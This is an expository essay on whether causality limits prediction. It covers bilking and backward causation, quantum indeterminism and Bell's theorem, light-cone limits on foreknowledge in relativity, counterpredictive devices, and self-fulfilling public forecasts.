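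Black replies that we can wait for the announcement and then interfere. If we don't toss the coin, Houdini's announcement has no later cause, although exactly similar announcements supposedly do. We might also try to make the coin land the other way. If we succeed, Houdini's perfect record ends. If we always fail, the announcement must somehow be influencing the coin, which would be strange, but the cause would still precede its effect.

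Garrett thinks neither version succeeds. Events of the same kind can have different causes on different occasions, as when a backup switch turns on a light that another switch normally controls. So perhaps the toss causes the announcement when there is a toss, and the act of preventing the toss causes it when there is none. Garrett admits that laws that worked this way would be weird, but argues they are possible. Our ability to defy Houdini by making the coin land the other way spoils his record only if we use it. Even if we sometimes do, the toss could still cause the announcement on the other occasions.

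In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) approaches the problem through a story about a tribe whose young men go away for six days to hunt lions. They spend two days travelling out, two hunting and two travelling back. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after four. He defends dancing for the last two days by saying that when an earlier chief danced for only four, the results were disastrous.

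To refute the chief, we could challenge him to dance after observers have reported that the young men were cowards. If he dances, the dance evidently does not guarantee bravery. If he mysteriously cannot move his legs, it looks as though the men's bravery makes the dance possible, rather than the dance causing the bravery. But Dummett describes another possible outcome, in which the chief dances and we later learn that the observers lied. If this happens often enough, the chief will start to treat his dancing as evidence that reports of cowardice are false.

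Dummett concludes that nobody can consistently hold three beliefs about an action and an event:

- the action makes the event more likely to have happened, or to happen;
- the agent is free to perform the action or not;
- the agent can find out about the event independently of whether they intend to perform the action.

People usually give up the last belief when they think about future events. For example, a person cannot find out whether they will catch a train without considering whether they intend to go to the station. People keep that belief for past events and conclude that they cannot influence the past. The chief instead keeps the first two beliefs, and Dummett knows of no argument that would force him to give up either one.

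Other philosophers have tried to describe worlds where bilking must fail. Roache (2009), in *Bilking the bilking argument*, imagines a wall between two regions whose causal processes run in opposite directions, so that each side sees the other's events in reverse. A sceptic from each side goes through a hole in the wall to prove that causation on the other side runs forwards. They can't both succeed, because forwards for one is backwards for the other. Neither has an advantage, so Roache infers that both fail and that causation in this world runs both ways.

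Price (2026), in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*, discusses the philosopher David Lewis's argument that a time traveller who tries to kill their grandfather will fail for some commonplace reason, such as a bad shot or a loss of nerve. Price used to argue that repeated failures would be too great a coincidence. He now accepts that this begs the question, since anyone who believes in time travel has a reason to expect such failures. But someone could defend Aristotle's theory that heavy bodies fall faster in the same way, by blaming accidents whenever an experiment threatens to refute it. Price concludes that time travel is not contradictory, but that it is reasonable to find it highly implausible. If so, premise (4) has strong support from science but is not a truth of logic.

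### When foreknowledge invites the same trouble

Dummett says people know some future events by predicting them from causal laws, and others because they intend to bring them about or prevent them. Neither kind of knowledge can be bilked. Someone who can predict from causal laws that an event will not happen can't also believe they can make it happen. Someone who knows they will miss a party because they have decided to stay at home loses that knowledge as soon as they accept a dare to go.

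The philosophers Bertrand Russell and A. J. Ayer held that people could have had a third kind of knowledge of the future, a memory of it that works like memory of the past. Because this memory would not depend on present causes or on anyone's intentions, it would be open to bilking, which means acting to prevent the event one foresees. A person who "remembered" tomorrow's coin toss could refuse to toss the coin.

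Laplace's intellect has knowledge of the first kind. Garrett points out that Black's argument does not need a deliberate saboteur, since a tree could happen to fall and stop the toss. The tree is a problem for Houdini because the causes of the toss are independent of his announcement, but not for Laplace's intellect, which has the tree in its data and calculates that it will fall.

A calculated forecast leads to a contradiction only if it is supposed to be infallible and reaches someone who is able and determined to defy it. Nobody can defy an eclipse forecast, because nobody can stop the moon, and a fallible forecast that someone defies is just wrong. Even when someone defies a supposedly infallible forecast, no effect comes before its cause, because the announcement of the forecast helps cause the defiance. The same is true of a machine that does the opposite of what is predicted, so such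 machines raise a problem about prediction but not about the direction of causation.

Foreknowledge can still make it look as though the future acts on the past. In another of Dummett's examples, a father hears that a ship sank two hours ago and prays that his son was among the survivors. The prayer makes sense if God knew at the time of the disaster that the father would pray, and saved the son for that reason. If God knew this by calculation, as Laplace's intellect would, the rescue would be a response to earlier facts that would lead to the prayer, so all its causes would precede it.

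### Atoms that decay without warning

Under the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world is not deterministic. Radioactive decay is the usual example. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, which means that half of a large sample decays in that time and half of the remainder decays in the next eight days. The chance that a particular atom survives for *t* days is 2^(−*t*/8). An atom's age doesn't affect its chance of decaying, so one that has lasted a month is as likely to last another eight days as one that formed this morning.

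On the standard reading, nothing inside the atom determines when it will decay. Of two atoms in exactly the same state, one may decay within a minute and the other next month. Even for an intellect that knew all the forces and positions, the best forecast that an atom will decay within eight days is therefore 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time.

Premise (2) is true here, because nothing in the present determines when the atom will decay. Premise (3) is also true, because only the decay itself reveals the answer. If premise (4) also holds, no mind, however intelligent, can reliably know the answer in advance.

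A world without determinism can still be highly predictable, because the same theory accurately predicts how large numbers of atoms behave. Out of a million iodine-131 atoms, about 500,000 will decay in eight days, and the actual number will be within 1,000 of that about 95% of the time.

### What Bell's theorem rules out

Perhaps atoms are like Laplace's urns, and physicists have not yet found the facts that settle when an atom decays. Physicists call such missing facts "hidden variables". Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics is incomplete. In 1964, John Bell proved that a large class of hidden-variable theories cannot match the predictions of quantum mechanics.

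A game illustrates the proof. Alice and Bob sit in distant laboratories and cannot communicate. Each tosses a coin and then answers "yes" or "no". They win if their answers match, unless both coins land heads, in which case their answers must differ.

Suppose hidden facts fix in advance what each player will answer after heads and after tails. For the players to win whenever at least one coin lands tails, Alice's tails answer must match both of Bob's answers, and Bob's tails answer must match both of Alice's. All four answers are then the same, so the players lose when both coins land heads. With fixed answers, they can therefore win in at most three of the four equally likely cases, or 75% of the time. But if the players take their answers from measurements on a pair of entangled particles, and let the coins decide which measurements to make, quantum mechanics predicts they can win about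 85% of the time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics* (2019), the theorem depends on two assumptions. Local causality means, roughly, that nothing in one laboratory influences the other faster than light. Measurement independence means the hidden facts do not vary with the measurements the experimenters will choose. Experiments since 1972 have repeatedly confirmed the quantum correlations, so theories that keep both assumptions are wrong. Deterministic theories that give up one of them remain possible.

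Bohmian mechanics violates local causality, because its particles always have exact positions and are guided by a wave in a way that can depend instantly on distant measurements. Laplace's intellect could calculate every result from the wave and the positions, but observers inside the world could not, because the theory implies that they can never learn the positions precisely enough to improve on the usual quantum probabilities.

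The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic, but it drops the assumption that each measurement has only one result. Instead, every possible result occurs in some branch of the world. Someone who knew the complete quantum state could predict all the branches, but an observer's question "Which result will I see?" would have no single answer, because the observer's later selves see different results.

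Superdeterminism gives up measurement independence. It holds that the shared past of the particles and the experimenters fixes both the hidden facts and the choice of measurements, and coordinates them. Retrocausal theories also give it up, but in them the later choice of measurement influences the earlier hidden facts. The physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard proposed this in 1947, but his supervisor, Louis de Broglie, would not let him publish it until 1953. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder considers the idea of a cause travelling back in time meaningless and would call all such theories superdeterministic.

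The bilking argument doesn't refute retrocausal theories, even though they involve real backward causation. To bilk a particle, an experimenter would have to discover its hidden state and then choose a measurement that doesn't fit. Price argued in 1996 that bilking is impossible if finding out about the earlier event disturbs it and breaks the correlation, and quantum measurements do disturb what they measure. Dummett's third belief therefore fails for these past events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds no good evidence that anyone could use such influences to send a signal to the past.

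The coin game shows why a deterministic theory does not make every result predictable. Suppose that before the tosses a forecaster could tell Alice and Bob how they will answer for every combination of coin results. If Alice's answer depended on Bob's coin, she could work out how his coin had landed as soon as she saw her own answer, so a message would have travelled faster than light. The same applies to Bob. If neither answer depended on the other player's coin, the forecasts would be fixed answers, which win at most 75% of the time. So if the players win 85% of the time and no message travels faster than light, nobody could have predicted all the answers.

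This reasoning assumes that the coins are independent of whatever the forecaster knows. Under superdeterminism they are not, but nobody has found a way to observe the hidden facts involved. For pairs of entangled particles, then, a ban on impossible messages implies that some future events are unpredictable. Premise (2) requires only that nothing *available* settles these events, so it can be true even if determinism is true.

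### Tomorrow's sea battle

If nothing in the present settles whether an atom will decay tomorrow, it is unclear whether "It will decay tomorrow" is already true or false. Aristotle raised this question about a sea battle. If it is true today that there will be a battle tomorrow, he reasoned, nobody can prevent it, and deliberating is pointless. To avoid this conclusion, he held that "There will be a battle" and "There will not be a battle" are neither true nor false yet, although the battle must either happen or not happen.

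Many logicians deny that an event is unavoidable just because it is true that it will happen. If it is true that there will be a battle, there will be one, but it does not follow that there has to be one. The medieval philosopher al-Farabi gave the example of Zayd, who will travel tomorrow. If this is already true, Zayd won't stay at home, but he still could.

The answer also depends on whether the future is as real as the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an event determined if something in the present is sufficient to bring it about, and determinate if it simply occurs at its later time. If all times are equally real, a woman's visit to her parents tomorrow can be determinate without being determined. It would then be true today that she will go, and her decision tomorrow would make it true. If the future does not exist yet, there may be no truth about her visit for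 anyone to know.

Whether omniscience includes undetermined events depends on how this dispute is resolved. If there is already a truth about when the atom will decay, and causality prevents minds inside time from reliably knowing it, no such mind can be omniscient. But if there is no such truth yet, a mind could know every truth without knowing when the atom will decay. The atom would then not show that unbounded intelligence is impossible, even if unbounded intelligence is defined as knowledge of every truth.

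Forecasters can leave the question open. As Dummett notes, someone who bets that a couple will not marry on a certain date wins or loses by what happens on that date, whatever the couple intended when the bet was made. The Brier score likewise compares the probabilities in a forecast with what happened.

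## An observer who sees only the past light cone

Laplace imagined an intellect that knows the complete state of the world at one instant. If relativity is correct, nobody inside a world like ours can collect those data in time to use them, because no influence travels faster than light. This is the strictest form of the claim that causality forbids omniscience. It applies even if the world is deterministic, the instruments are perfect and the forecaster can calculate without limit.

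In relativity, an event is a single place at a single moment. The past light cone of an event contains every event from which light, or anything slower, could have reached it. Sunlight takes about 500 seconds to reach the earth, so the sun as it was 500 seconds ago is in our past light cone, but the sun as it is now is not. If the sun went dark now, nobody on earth could find out for about 500 seconds. The philosopher of science JB Manchak (2025) points out in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* that the observable universe is the past light cone of the earth today.

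An event *q* belongs to *J*⁻(*p*), the past light cone of *p*, if a path that never exceeds the speed of light leads from *q* forwards in time to *p*. Without gravity, this means the distance between the two events is at most *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time from *q* to *p*.

Suppose someone knows everything about a region of space at one instant. This information fully determines any later event whose influences must all have come through the region. These events make up the region's domain of dependence. In a ball with a radius of one light-hour, the distance light travels in an hour, the information determines what happens at the centre for an hour. Halfway to the edge, it determines what happens for only half an hour, because light from outside the ball can arrive after that.

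An event *p* belongs to *D*⁺(*S*), the future domain of dependence of a region *S*, if every path into *p* at or below the speed of light crosses *S* when we trace it back far enough. *Prediction in General Relativity* (Geroch, 1977) gives electromagnetism as an example. If we know the electromagnetic field on *S*, Maxwell's equations allow at most one field throughout *D*⁺(*S*).

Newton's physics sets no limit on speed, so it has no domain of dependence. Geroch describes two rocket ships that bounce a mass between them faster and faster, until the ships escape to infinity in a finite time. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, so objects that were nowhere in space when the forecaster collected the data could later rush in from infinity. Relativity's speed limit rules this out in ordinary spacetime, which makes it easier to say what the present determines, but it also makes it harder for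 an observer to find out what the present state is.

### What will happen here in one hour

Suppose an observer at noon wants to be certain what will happen at the same spot at one o'clock. Light travels about 1.08 billion kilometres in an hour, which is farther than Jupiter ever gets from the earth. Anything within that distance at noon could affect the spot by one o'clock, so the observer needs to know the state of that whole region at noon.

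Light that leaves the edge of the ball at noon arrives at exactly one o'clock. Nothing can bring the data sooner, so the observer gets the last necessary piece only when the event happens. By 12:30 the observer could have seen the noon state of everything within half a light-hour, which is only an eighth of the ball's volume. At 12:59 the noon state of about 5% of the volume is still out of view.

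Older data don't solve the problem. To work out the one o'clock event from the state of the world at eleven, the observer would need to know the state of everything within two light-hours, but by noon the light that left at eleven has arrived only from within one light-hour. However far back the observer starts, data from a shell one light-hour thick are missing.

The observer cannot solve this problem by sending out others to collect data, either. Geroch imagines many of them recording every part of a region and bringing back the results. By the time they have all returned, the event to be predicted has already happened, so the observer can make only a retrodiction, a conclusion about the past. A mind spread across the solar system would have the same difficulty, because its parts could not pool their data faster than light.

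In *Classical uncertainty in predicting the future*, Düztaş (2018) argues that the missing region grows as a forecast reaches further ahead. In one example, a physicist with a perfect theory predicts a particle's path, but gamma rays from a distant galaxy arrive after the forecast and push the particle off course. The rays set out long before the physicist made the forecast, but nobody could have known about them. Düztaş concludes that no observer can predict any future event with certainty. This is slightly too general, because there are exceptions in some universes with an unusual shape.

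In a universe like ours, premise (2) is true even under determinism, because the information available to the observer at noon doesn't determine what will happen at one o'clock. Premise (3), that only the future event carries the missing information, looks wrong, because some of that information already exists at noon, beyond Jupiter.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, would defend something close to premise (3). If an event is too far away for light to pass between it and the observer at noon, some moving observers date it before noon and others date it after. Relativity therefore gives no objective sense in which it has already happened. Ismael writes, "As we get more future, we also get more past", and the missing data are in this sense information from the future. Someone who thinks that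 all events are equally real could reply that the distant ones exist whatever their order, but the forecaster lacks the data on either view.

### Determinism without perfect prediction

Philosophers have used this limit in the debate about free will. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, call it the "light-cone limit" and illustrate it with a chain of 5,000 dominoes. The last domino should fall after 500 seconds and trip a switch that lights a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. As the first domino falls, a flare leaves the sun, and its radiation disables the switch just before the last domino reaches it. Nobody could have known about the flare when the chain started, even if every step was deterministic.

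They criticise an argument that determinism rules out free will. In one version, a goddess, Diana, creates a fertilised egg after calculating that it will grow into a man, Manny, who steals $100 thirty years later. Manny does not seem to act freely. According to the argument, anyone in a deterministic world is in the same position as Manny, so nobody there has free will.

Deery and Nahmias reply that Diana could not have made the calculation. Aliens almost 30 light-years away might send a message just as she creates the egg. The message would reach Earth shortly before the theft, and Manny might stay home to watch the news. Defenders of the argument can place Diana outside the universe, where she sees everything at once. Deery and Nahmias answer that the argument then relies on a supernatural being as well as on determinism.

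This may not settle the debate about free will, because a manipulator who was right 99 times in 100 might seem as threatening as an infallible one. Deery and Nahmias exempt from the limit any events that Diana could shield completely from outside influences, though they think this is impossible for human actions over any long period. They also grant that the earth is "a relatively closed system", so some forecasts of the near future might succeed.

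### Universes in which certainty is possible

Einstein's general theory of relativity allows spacetime to have many shapes, and in some of them an observer could predict the future with certainty. Geroch's definition of prediction makes it possible to say which. An observer who has finished collecting data can predict an event if two conditions hold:

- every signal that could influence the event must have passed through the region the observer could have learned about;
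- the event is not already in the observer's past, since that would make the conclusion a retrodiction.

In flat spacetime, which has no gravity, no event meets both conditions. Suppose a flash of light will reach the observer's location at one o'clock. At noon it is one light-hour away. At eleven it was two light-hours away, but by noon the observer can have seen only what was within one light-hour at eleven. However far back we trace the flash, it was too far away for the observer to have seen it by noon.

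In Einstein's static universe, by contrast, space is finite but has no edge, like a three-dimensional version of a ball's surface. Once light from the far side has had time to arrive, an observer can have seen the complete state of space at some earlier instant. Under deterministic laws, that state fixes the observer's whole future.

Geroch reported that observers can predict events in their own future only in a "closed" universe, one whose space is finite and has no edge, and credited an underlying theorem to the philosopher John Earman. *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?* (Manchak 2008) also proves this result. Suppose that data on some slice of space fix an event in the observer's future, and that the whole slice is in the observer's past light cone. Everything on the slice can influence the observer, and so can also influence the later event. If the slice had an edge, something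 just outside it could also influence the event, so the data would not fix the event. The slice must also be finite, because only a limited region can influence the event in a limited time. Since the slice is finite and has no edge, the universe is closed.

Even in a closed universe, an observer's past light cone may not wrap round the whole of space. *Open and Closed Universes, Initial Singularities and Inflation* lists examples in which it never does, including de Sitter spacetime, which expands too fast for light to get all the way round. Many cosmologists think that our own universe went through a burst of very rapid expansion, called inflation. According to *Singularities in Inflationary Cosmology*, it is unreasonable to expect light cones to wrap round in most models of inflation.

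In Einstein's static universe, causes precede their effects and nothing travels faster than light, yet an observer could have all the data that determine the future. Premise (4) therefore rules out complete foreknowledge only if we add an assumption about the shape of spacetime.

### Manchak's stricter definition

An observer in a closed universe might have data that determine the future but be unable to tell, because another universe could contain the same data and continue differently. Manchak therefore proposes a stricter definition. An event is "genuinely" predictable if it meets Geroch's conditions and if every universe with an exact copy of the observer's past light cone also has a matching copy of the event's past. The definition considers only universes that are not part of a larger one.

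Manchak proves that no event in the observer's future meets this standard. Genuine predictions are possible at most for events on the boundary of the past light cone, and those predictions are about to become retrodictions. For any forecast, Manchak constructs a rival universe by removing a thin set of points, including the predicted event, from the observer's universe. The cut leaves the observer's past light cone intact. The laws still hold at every remaining point, because Einstein's equations relate each point only to its immediate surroundings. Joining two of these cut copies prevents anyone from simply filling in the hole. The observer has the same data in the new universe, but the predicted event is missing.

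Geroch noticed that radiation could come out of a hole in spacetime without warning, and suggested a version of general relativity that excludes holes. Lesourd (2021), in *Observations and predictions from past lightcones*, shows that under further assumptions an observer can make genuine predictions slightly into the future. One of these assumptions is that the data on a surface, together with Einstein's equations, determine everything in that surface's domain of dependence. Determinism depends on similar assumptions. According to *Determinism and General Relativity* (2020), whether general relativity is deterministic depends on which spacetimes are physically reasonable.

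In the 2025 essay, Manchak uses similar surgery to argue that even the combined observations of every possible observer would not reveal which universe they live in. The proof uses wormholes to link infinitely many copies of a universe, and places the wormholes so that every past light cone in the original has an exact copy somewhere in the chain.

The proof does not cover universes with a "God point", an event whose past light cone is the whole of spacetime. Manchak notes that such universes, including Gödel's, must allow a kind of time travel, so premise (4) is false in them.

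On the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a critic objected that the result about combined observations sets too high a standard for knowledge. By that standard, the critic argued, nobody knows that the universe is more than three seconds old, because a universe that had just begun could contain all our memories. Manchak replied that the result holds even if we assume the laws we find nearby apply everywhere, so it requires less scepticism than the critic supposes.

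### Forecasts that succeed anyway

M. L. Hogarth, who used a definition of prediction similar to Geroch's in 1993, wrote that "the prospect of predicting the future looks pretty bleak". McCoy (2015), in *Prediction in general relativity*, argues that the results about prediction rest on an implausible definition of it. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory partly because it correctly predicted a slow shift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight by the sun. Under Geroch's conditions these are not predictions, because they either concern the past or rely on assumptions about things nobody has observed.

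Hogarth assumed that observers can know everything in their past light cones. McCoy replies that no physical observer could, because matter scatters and absorbs light. In an almost empty universe, radiation dense enough to carry all the data would bend spacetime. Physicists therefore always fill gaps in their data with reasonable assumptions. McCoy sees no reason why they may do this for the past but not for regions they cannot see yet. They have the same kind of evidence for these assumptions as for expecting Einstein's equations to hold tomorrow.

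One of McCoy's examples is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from the early universe that looks almost the same in every direction. We can reasonably expect it to still look that way in a thousand years, although the radiation that arrives then will have come from places outside our present light cone.

McCoy also doubts that Manchak's holes threaten real forecasts, since no hole in spacetime has ever spoiled one. Any event that an instrument can register takes up some space and time, so if only a thin set of points were missing, the observer's forecast would still come true as far as anyone could measure. Most of a larger hole could be filled in, and Manchak's definition excludes universes where this is possible.

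None of this refutes the theorems, which McCoy accepts as mathematics. They rule out certainty, and McCoy defends knowledge that could turn out to be wrong. But McCoy also counts conclusions about the past as "predictions". That is normal in cosmology, where *What kind of science is cosmology?* (2009) calls researchers "prophets for the past". It makes Mercury a weak example here, though, because astronomers had known about the shift in its orbit for decades before Einstein explained it. The bending of starlight is a better example. To measure it, astronomers travelled to Brazil and the African island of Príncipe in 1919, in time for a total eclipse they had forecast.

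Certainty about an eclipse a year ahead would require data from everywhere within a light-year. Astronomers predict eclipses without most of these data because hardly anything out there could make the forecast wrong. Only something very massive could noticeably shift the moon, and massive bodies move slowly compared with light. A star approaching at 300 kilometres per second, a thousandth of the speed of light, would take about 1,000 years to cover one light-year, while its light would take one year, so astronomers would have centuries of warning.

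Only things that travel at or near the speed of light can arrive with little or no warning, and they rarely do much damage. Deery and Nahmias mention a solar flare that cut off electricity to six million people in Québec for nine hours in 1989. Even in that case, the charged particles that caused the blackout took more than a day to arrive, while light from the eruption took about eight minutes.

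Losing certainty can worsen a forecast's Brier score very little. Suppose there is one chance in a million that something beyond the light cone will prevent a forecast eclipse. The best possible forecast then gives the eclipse a 99.9999% chance and has an expected score of about 0.000001, compared with 0.21 for the event with a 70% chance.

Causality therefore rules out certainty but still allows most useful prediction. It also explains little of what forecasters get wrong about events on earth. Light could travel halfway round the planet in less than a tenth of a second, so almost everything that has ever happened here is already in every forecaster's past light cone. A forecaster with better instruments could have known what voters told their friends yesterday or how warm the Pacific was this morning.

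## A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

A predictor can fail even with complete information. One example uses a box with a red light and a green light on top, and a red button and a green button in front. At 11:59 the predictor has to press the button that matches the light it expects to see at noon. A simple circuit inside the box connects each button to the opposite light, so whichever button the predictor presses, the light of the other color comes on at noon.

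Philosophers call such a machine a counterpredictive device. It needs no randomness, intelligence or free will. A short program that takes in a 0 or a 1 and prints the other digit does the same job. Ismael points out that Newton's equations clearly allow a tabletop version. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a superintelligent predictor in front of the box. The predictor knows every law of physics and exactly how the box works, and has all the computing power it needs, but its prediction is still wrong every time.

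The puzzle, known as the paradox of predictability, has four steps.

1. If determinism is true, this morning's state of the world and the laws of nature fix which light will come on at noon.
2. A predictor that knows that state and those laws, and can calculate without limit, can work out which light it will be.
3. At 11:59 the predictor presses the button for that light.
4. The box turns on the other light.

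The first three steps imply that the prediction is right, but the fourth implies that it is wrong. Since anyone can build the box, most philosophers look for the mistake in the description of the predictor. Ismael compares the puzzle to puzzles about time travel. In a deterministic world, complete data about the past amounts to information about the future, so giving the box a prediction based on that data is like sending it a message from the future.

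### What has to give way

In two articles from 1950, Popper argued that a calculator cannot fully predict its own future, and concluded that even Newton's physics is not deterministic. One obstacle is physical, since the calculator would need complete information about itself, including its own work on the prediction. The other comes from Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Popper inferred that a calculator can't always predict which questions it will be able to answer later. According to Takács, he also held that a predictor that affects its target forms a single system with it, so predicting the target means predicting itself.

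Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, are not convinced by the argument from Gödel, because an engineer could build a calculator that prints an error message whenever it meets the kind of question the argument relies on, and that message would be easy to predict.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes a version in which nobody announces the prediction. A person wants above all to prove a predictor wrong, has the same data as the predictor, and can repeat its calculation. If the data implied that this person would turn left, the person would work this out and turn right, and the data would have implied something false. Accurate data cannot do that, so they must imply nothing about which way the person will turn.

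Scriven rejects the idea that determinism means predictability in principle. The choice still has causes, and someone could explain it exactly afterwards. Learning more about the person makes some new predictions possible, but once the person has the same knowledge, they can make new choices that nobody can predict. Scriven applies the result to God, who could know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or by taking away our ability to defy it.

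In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's proof has a hidden premise. The predictor and the person being predicted each have to work out what the other will calculate, and Scriven assumes that both can finish. If only the predictor finishes, the other person can't discover the prediction in time to defy it, and it comes true. If only the other person finishes, the predictor has to guess.

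Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor, someone with enough computing power could escape it, but they also think that for any given person, a predictor with enough computing power could succeed. It does not follow that one person could escape every possible predictor. Their reply allows intelligence to be unbounded in the sense that every level can be exceeded, because a more powerful predictor can always predict a person who escaped the last one.

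The red–green box does not have this weakness, because it receives the prediction and has nothing to calculate. Rummens and Cuypers express the problem as an equation. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the target's action, each either 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but a target that receives the prediction and does the opposite makes *A* = not-*P*. Together these require *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution, however fast the predictor is.

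Suppose a predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Anyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the target will choose 1. But if the predictor printed 1, the target would choose 0.

The predictor can therefore know what will happen and still be unable to say so truthfully. Premise (3), that answering the question requires information found only in the future event, is false in this case. The box also isn't evidence against omniscience, which requires knowing every truth but doesn't require being able to announce it to every audience.

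Rummens and Cuypers argue that the problem arises because the predictor is part of the world. Its prediction is a physical event, and the laws fix both the prediction and the target's action, so nothing guarantees that the two will match. An observer outside the universe, whose predictions affected nothing in it, could always be right, even about the failures of predictors inside it. On this view, determinism can still be true, but it does not imply that anything inside the world could predict everything that happens there.

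People inside the world still make good predictions when their influence on what they predict is small enough to ignore. A computer that calculates Jupiter's orbit pulls on Jupiter through gravity, but far too weakly to affect the forecast.

Ismael gives two reasons why no predictor inside the world could foresee everything. The first is that it would lack some of the data. In relativity, information from outside its past light cone can't reach it. Even in Newton's physics, a list of everything that exists would not be enough, because the predictor would also have to know that the list was complete. The second reason is that the predictor's announcement helps determine which light comes on, so the calculation needs its own result as an input. The same kind of self-reference underlies David Wolpert's general theorem about knowers.

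The prediction fails more because it is announced than because data are missing. In Einstein's static universe, an observer could have seen the whole of space as it was at an earlier instant, but the machine would still make every announced prediction false.

Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the puzzle shows nothing about determinism, only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. Physically, the green button is a switch for the red light. A predictor that knows the wiring can turn on either light, and knows which one will come on once it has decided which button to press. This explanation seems right for the box.

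### Guessing the data

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst argues that missing data can't explain the predictor's failure, because a predictor might guess the data correctly. In his example, a scientist named Avi guesses the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at some past time. Her colleague Trey calculates which light a red–green box will show if her guess is right, and gives the result to the box, which then shows the other light. If Trey calculated correctly, Avi's guess was wrong, and any other guess would have been wrong too. Dorst finds it mysterious that Trey's plans for the future should guarantee that Avi fails, since she was guessing about the past and the laws.

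Dorst's answer is the Humean view, on which laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens and do not force anything to happen. The light the box shows is one of those events. Avi's guess helps to cause it, and so helps to make the laws different from the ones she guessed. Dorst compares her to someone who has to name a melody by playing a note on the piano that is producing it, which changes the melody. Dorst sees no comparable explanation if the laws already exist and govern what happens.

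This solution, which Ismael proposed in 2016 and later dropped, requires a theory of time as well as a theory of laws. If future events are already as real as present ones, the complete summary is already settled when Avi makes her guess. Dorst therefore needs a theory in which the future does not exist yet, and he acknowledges that such theories are hard to reconcile with relativity.

A simpler explanation is that Trey's calculation has to go wrong, even if Avi's guess is right. To work out which light will come on, Trey needs to know what he will tell the box. If he assumes he will say "red", the calculation gives green, so he has to say "green" instead. If he assumes he will say "green", it gives red. He therefore can't both calculate correctly and give the box his answer, whether laws summarise events or govern them.

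### When a public forecast can come true

Most audiences are less contrary than the box. Let *f*(*p*) be what happens if a forecaster publishes the forecast *p*. The forecast comes true only if

*f*(*p*) = *p*

A value of *p* that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. The red–green box has none, because "red" leads to green and "green" leads to red. Rummens and Cuypers also describe the opposite kind of machine, which always does what it is told it will do, so every forecast is a fixed point.

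Election turnout can fall between these extremes. Suppose that people are less likely to vote when they expect many others to, and that a published turnout forecast *p* leads to a turnout of 0.8 − 0.5*p*. If the forecaster publishes 80%, only 40% of people vote. If the forecaster publishes 40%, 60% vote. To find a forecast that comes true, we solve

*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*

which gives *p* = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. If the forecaster publishes 53.3%, then 53.3% of people vote. The public reacts to this forecast as it would to any other, but the forecaster has already allowed for the reaction.

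A forecaster who didn't know the formula could find this number by trial and error over a series of similar elections. If they started with a forecast of 80% and published each result as the next forecast, the results would be 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and 52.5%. Each forecast is half as far from 53.3% as the one before.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether someone who can forecast a social event privately can also publish a correct forecast of it. For example, if farmers read that wheat will be expensive next year, they may plant more of it, and the price may fall. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast exists if the possible outcomes lie within fixed limits and the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon, later a pioneer of AI, published a similar result that year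 about elections. He allowed for both a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the predicted winner, and an underdog effect, in which they move towards the predicted loser.

When the forecast is a single percentage, the result can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So as the forecast rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, the result must equal it at some point. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to forecasts of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five candidates.

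Votes come in whole numbers, so real vote shares are never perfectly continuous. In an election with three voters, nobody can get 53.3%. This hardly matters with millions of voters and a forecast rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, but larger jumps in vote share do matter. Scriven objects that a jump is likely at a forecast of exactly 50%, where the predicted winner changes.

Suppose a candidate has 55% support, but a tenth of the electorate will desert the candidate if a win is forecast. Any forecast above 50% then produces a result of 45%, and any forecast of 50% or less produces 55%. No forecast comes true, so these voters behave like the red–green box. If only 3% of the electorate would desert, a forecast of 52% would come true.

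Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. Scriven notes that Simon's forecaster needs to know how people would vote without a forecast and how they respond to one. Someone rich enough to repeat the polling could learn the same things and try to spoil the forecast.

A vaguer forecast is often safe. A forecast of "between 44% and 56%" comes true however the voters in the example react, just as "red or green" is always true of the box. Scriven observes that forecasters can be more confident when they make less precise predictions.

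Forecasting a probability doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the box reads the predicted probability of green, then shows red if it is 50% or more and green if it is less. The predictor's best possible Brier score is 0.25, which it gets by forecasting 50%. An onlooker who knows the forecast and the wiring before noon can work out which light will come on and score a perfect 0, so the predictor's 0.25 isn't due to irreducible uncertainty. If the box instead used a randomiser to show green with a probability of one minus the forecast, a forecast of 50% would be exactly right, because it would make the true probability 50%.

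Some responses have several fixed points. If depositors withdraw their money only when a trusted forecaster says their bank will fail, then "The bank will fail" and "The bank will survive" would each come true if the forecaster announced it. Ismael gives a purer example by asking a predictor, "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Any answer is correct, so the predictor can choose the one whose effects it prefers. A perfect record on questions like these shows influence over the audience rather than foresight.

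### Keeping the forecast secret

If a predictor with complete data put its forecast in a sealed envelope while someone else pressed a button, it could predict the box's light like any other event.

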